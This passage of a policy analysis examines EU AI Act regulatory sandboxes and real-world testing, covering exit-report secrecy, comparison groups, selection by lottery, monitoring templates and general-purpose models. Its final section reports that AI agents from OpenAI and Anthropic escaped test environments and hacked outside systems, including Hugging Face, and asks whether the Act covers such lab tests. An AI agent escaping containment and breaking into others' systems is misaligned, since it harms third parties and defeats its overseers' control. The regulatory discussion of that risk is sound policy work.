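|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the plan? | The authority agrees it with the firm | The authority approves it, in some countries by not replying within 30 days | The authority agrees it with the firm |
| Time limit | Set in the plan | Six months, plus six more | Six months, plus six more |
| Protection from AI Act fines? | Yes, on conditions | No | No |
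| Entry in the EU database? | No general rule | Yes, with some exceptions | No EU requirement |
| Must people be able to reverse or ignore the AI's decisions? | Depends on the plan | Yes | No EU requirement |

In both kinds of outside test, participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw. A job applicant may find it hard to refuse if the employer is running the test, so authorities should check that refusal has no effect on the application.

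Article 60a omits the rule on reversing decisions, presumably because nobody can reverse the braking of a car. The omission of registration is harder to explain. Pedestrians near a test vehicle probably do not count as participants, so nobody has to ask for their consent, but a public register entry would at least let them find out about the test.

There is a good case for more real-world testing, since TORTUS could not have found the flaw in its guardrail without real clinicians. But Article 60 requires a firm to report the outcome to the authority, not to the public, so other firms may repeat its mistakes.

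### A sandbox at the AI Office

The omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, but only for systems that the office itself supervises. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model would therefore have to use a national sandbox. Small firms get priority in the EU-level sandbox too, but this will make little difference because few of them own a general-purpose model or run a platform with 45 million users.

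The office would be advising some of the world's largest technology companies while being their only supervisor under the Act. It could not fine them for following its advice, so bad guidance would be harmful. The office may also have too few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers over advanced models began in August. The same office must now supervise chatbots, platforms and model developers. The sandbox should probably wait until the office has enough staff to run it without taking them from enforcement.

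### The detailed rules and the Council's recommendation

The Commission published its draft of the detailed rules in December 2025 and asked for comments by January. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, sent formal comments in March. The Commission had not adopted the rules by April and does not seem to have published a final version since.

The draft needs changes anyway, because it still gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline for opening sandboxes. The omnibus also requires the final rules to cover how authorities work together and how data-protection authorities take part (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*). A committee will consider the rules before they are adopted, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The final version should also require safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious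 incidents in every test on real people. The draft asks for both only "when considered necessary".

On 4 December 2026 the Council announced that member states had agreed common principles for sandboxes in any field. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the recommendation calls on governments to set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover eligibility, liability and exit, and to have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. It also gives governments and the Commission guidance on collecting and analysing results. The Council wants joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes too, which could be the most useful part if it leads authorities to measure the same things.

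The non-binding recommendation is broader than the AI Act because it accepts that a sandbox may include temporary exemptions from the law. Divissenko calls the Commission's proposal for it "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". If that is right, the evidence on waivers also applies here, and governments should ask for more than a firm's own account before they turn an exemption into a general rule. 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note on the proposal, records that there was no impact assessment. The lack of one is easier to excuse for non-binding advice than it was for the due-diligence law, but governments will have little evidence on which of the principles work.

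### How ready the member states are

In August 2025, Deirdre Ahern found that one member state, Spain, had a working AI sandbox. Five were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. Marcelin (2026) repeats these figures in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, but they cover only 26 of the 27 member states. The count is more than a year old, and some of the 16 have probably started since.

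Marcelin, who works for the European Parliament's research service, describes three difficulties with sandboxes. Authorities have to design them to suit products at different stages, because a firm with an early prototype needs different help from one almost ready to sell. National authorities will have unequal resources, so firms might choose the least demanding sandbox. And governments had to recruit and train staff before they had seen the Commission's rules.

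The omnibus eased the third difficulty by giving countries an extra year. They can also join an existing sandbox, which should suit small states. But since August 2026 the national authorities have also shared responsibility for enforcing the Act's bans and its new transparency rules, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The draft rules would make it easier for firms to pick a lenient sandbox, because any provider covered by the Act could apply to any sandbox. The rules also aim for authorities to recognise each other's results, so a favourable report from a lenient authority could help a firm throughout the EU. Common minimum tests for each type of product would reduce this risk more than common application forms.

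If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes three months to decide on applications, the first firms will enter on 2 November 2027. The duties for recruitment and credit programs start a month later, so the sandbox will do little to prepare firms for them. Makers of medical devices and other products will still have nine months before their duties start.

### Whether exit reports become public

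The Bundesnetzagentur tells firms that the lessons from sandboxes "are made available to all AI innovators". But under Article 57, an authority can publish a firm's exit report only if the firm explicitly agrees. The Commission and the board of national authorities also need the firm's agreement to read it, so a firm whose test went badly could keep the details from regulators in 26 other countries.

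The authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, that cover incidents and lessons. These could be valuable, but the first is not due until a year after a sandbox opens. A sandbox that opens in August 2027 would have its first report due in August 2028, when the last high-risk duties begin.

The British evidence favours publication, since other makers can learn from the failures in the AI Airlock but not from those in the FCA's sandbox. The argument for secrecy is that firms will hide problems from the authority if they expect them to be published. That concern is reasonable for trade secrets and for early mistakes the firm has already corrected, but much weaker for what buyers need to know, such as how many people took part, which faults remained and what nobody tested.

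An authority could agree on those items with the firm in the plan, before either knows the results. Some applicants would refuse, but the sandbox is voluntary and has benefits that the public pays for. The Commission could make this the normal practice in its final rules, and the firm would still give the explicit agreement that Article 57 requires.

### Counting harm against a comparison group

The annual reports must cover incidents, but Article 57 does not require an estimate of how many incidents would have happened without the AI. The lack of a similar estimate made the complaint record of Utah's legal sandbox hard to interpret.

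In the hiring example, the plan could assign applicants at random to the program or to the employer's usual process. Experienced recruiters would then review the rejections without knowing which method produced each one. If the usual process wrongly rejects 10 per cent of suitable applicants, the test would need about 1,800 suitable applicants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 13 per cent. A large employer could reach that number within a few months.

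Rare harms are harder to detect. To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000 users, a study needs about 23,500 people in each group. If all 27 countries ran ten tests a year with 200 people each, they would include 54,000 people, which is just enough. But the authorities could combine the results only if they defined harm in the same way and tested fairly similar products. The Council's joint guidance on evaluation would be a good place to agree on the definitions, but that opportunity would be lost if the guidance covered only participant satisfaction.

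A comparison group takes time and money, and a start-up with two customers cannot provide one. In that case, the authority could compare the program's decisions with people's past decisions, which is less reliable because the applicants and the jobs may have changed.

### Whom to admit

The draft selection criteria favour mature and economically viable projects. This seems sensible when places are scarce, but it would make the sandbox look more effective than it is, as happened with the FCA's survival figures. As Fahy's interviews suggest, it could also exclude firms that cannot afford a lawyer, which may need the help most.

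Authorities could set a minimum standard for safety and readiness, and then choose by lottery among the firms that meet it. Researchers could compare winners and losers a few years later, largely without the selection effect. Spain and the MHRA each drew only about 40 to 50 applications per round, so one country's lottery would be too small to reveal much. A shared design across many countries could work, but the Commission would have to permit lotteries in the final rules, because the draft requires authorities to weigh the merits of each application.

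A lottery might admit a dull project and reject one that raises an important legal question. Authorities could reserve a few places for projects that raise such questions and leave them out of the comparison. A lottery also would not resolve Allen's objection that careless firms do not apply at all. Inspections are the only good way to reach those firms.

### Limiting duplicate duties

By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where another product law makes one of the AI Act's duties unnecessary. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The final text may therefore not take effect until February 2028, which would leave manufacturers that wait for it only six months to prepare before the duties for products begin.

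The European Parliament and Council set useful limits on this power. The Commission may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include risk management, data quality and human oversight. It cannot use this power to remove monitoring after sale or the reporting of serious incidents, which are covered elsewhere in the Act. The evidence on medical AI suggests that this is the right division, because small tests miss rare faults.

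Manufacturers can already combine the AI Act's risk and quality paperwork with what they do under other laws, and the Commission must issue guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. Combining the paperwork saves money without removing any checks. The Commission should therefore limit a requirement only where manufacturers would still have to repeat the same test after combining the paperwork. It should be most cautious about new kinds of software, given Rogers's results for newer devices.

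### Monitoring after sale

The original Act required the Commission to set one binding template for the plan each provider must write to monitor its product. The omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Legislators wanted to give providers more flexibility, and a radiology program does need different measurements from a hiring program.

However, regulators can only compare products if providers count some of the same things. The evidence suggests four that the template should include:

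- The number of times people used the system, because Utah's complaints would have meant little without a count of services.
- Errors that remained after a person had checked the output, which TORTUS did not measure.
- How often staff overruled the system, and whether this changed over time, to catch any over-reliance of the kind suspected in Glasgow.
- Results for different groups of people, which individual complaints cannot reveal.

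Providers should also record which version of the system produced each result. A voluntary template may achieve most of this if inspectors ask for the same numbers when they visit, because firms would then have good reason to collect them.

### Models that change every few months

Most of the evidence on lighter rules comes from narrow products, such as soft contact lenses, and firms in the AI Airlock tested one use at a time. A general-purpose model can write a cover letter, summarise a medical record and operate a computer, and its developer may replace it within months. A good result for one use of one version is therefore weak evidence about other uses or later versions.

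If a sandbox test runs for a year with 1,000 users, nobody is harmed and the model stays the same, the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate of harm at 0.3 per cent. If the supplier replaces the model every four months, each version has only about 333 users, and the limit for each is 0.9 per cent. The 0.3 per cent figure is still nearly right if the versions share most of their faults, which they may, but nobody can know this in advance. If a project takes as long as the ICO's have, its exit report might describe a model that is no longer on sale.

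The methods transfer better than the results. TORTUS can run much the same check for invented passages on a new model. Sandboxes could require an update plan like NHS England's, which covered a change of the underlying language model. An exit report could also state that its findings lapse when the model changes unless the firm repeats the tests and passes. Rogers's finding about old devices transfers worst, because no general-purpose model has decades of known failures.

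The sandboxes are also for AI systems, meaning finished products, not the models themselves. Developers of the most advanced models have separate duties to address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes the whole Act as a space for perpetual experimentation. That is a fair description for these models, although the experiments mostly take place inside the companies.

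### Laboratories' own tests

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In July, for example, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Stan reported. These environments were sandboxes in the engineers' sense, with no regulator involved. By October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the Act's enforcement. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as December.

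Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market. The exclusion is meant to let people experiment without meeting the rules for finished products, and it seems to fit an internal test of an unreleased model well.

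The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check compliance. An agent that escapes during a laboratory test and breaks into another company's computers plainly affects the real world, but the escape is an accident and does not fit that definition easily. This exception is therefore a weaker argument against applying the exclusion than it looks.

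A better reply is that the exclusion for work before sale seems not to apply if the agent ran on a released model, or on a new version of one. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may arise from their development, sale or use, and to report serious incidents. The dispute may therefore depend on which model each company was testing, and on whether an unreleased successor counts as a new model or as a later stage of the old one. The Commission can give its view, but the EU's courts would make the final decision.

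Ordinary law, including liability for damage, still applies in either case. Legislators could also add a narrow duty to contain risky tests, and to report any that harm outsiders, without imposing the rest of the Act on researchers. Few university projects would have to file such a report.

The answer affects the sandboxes too. A company that tests an agent in an EU sandbox must agree on a plan, accept supervision and reduce any significant risk. If the exclusion is broad, the company can run the same agent on its own servers without meeting these requirements or risking fines under the Act. Companies would then face the least supervision while testing the systems they understand least, and the AI Office might learn that an agent had escaped only if the company chose to disclose it.
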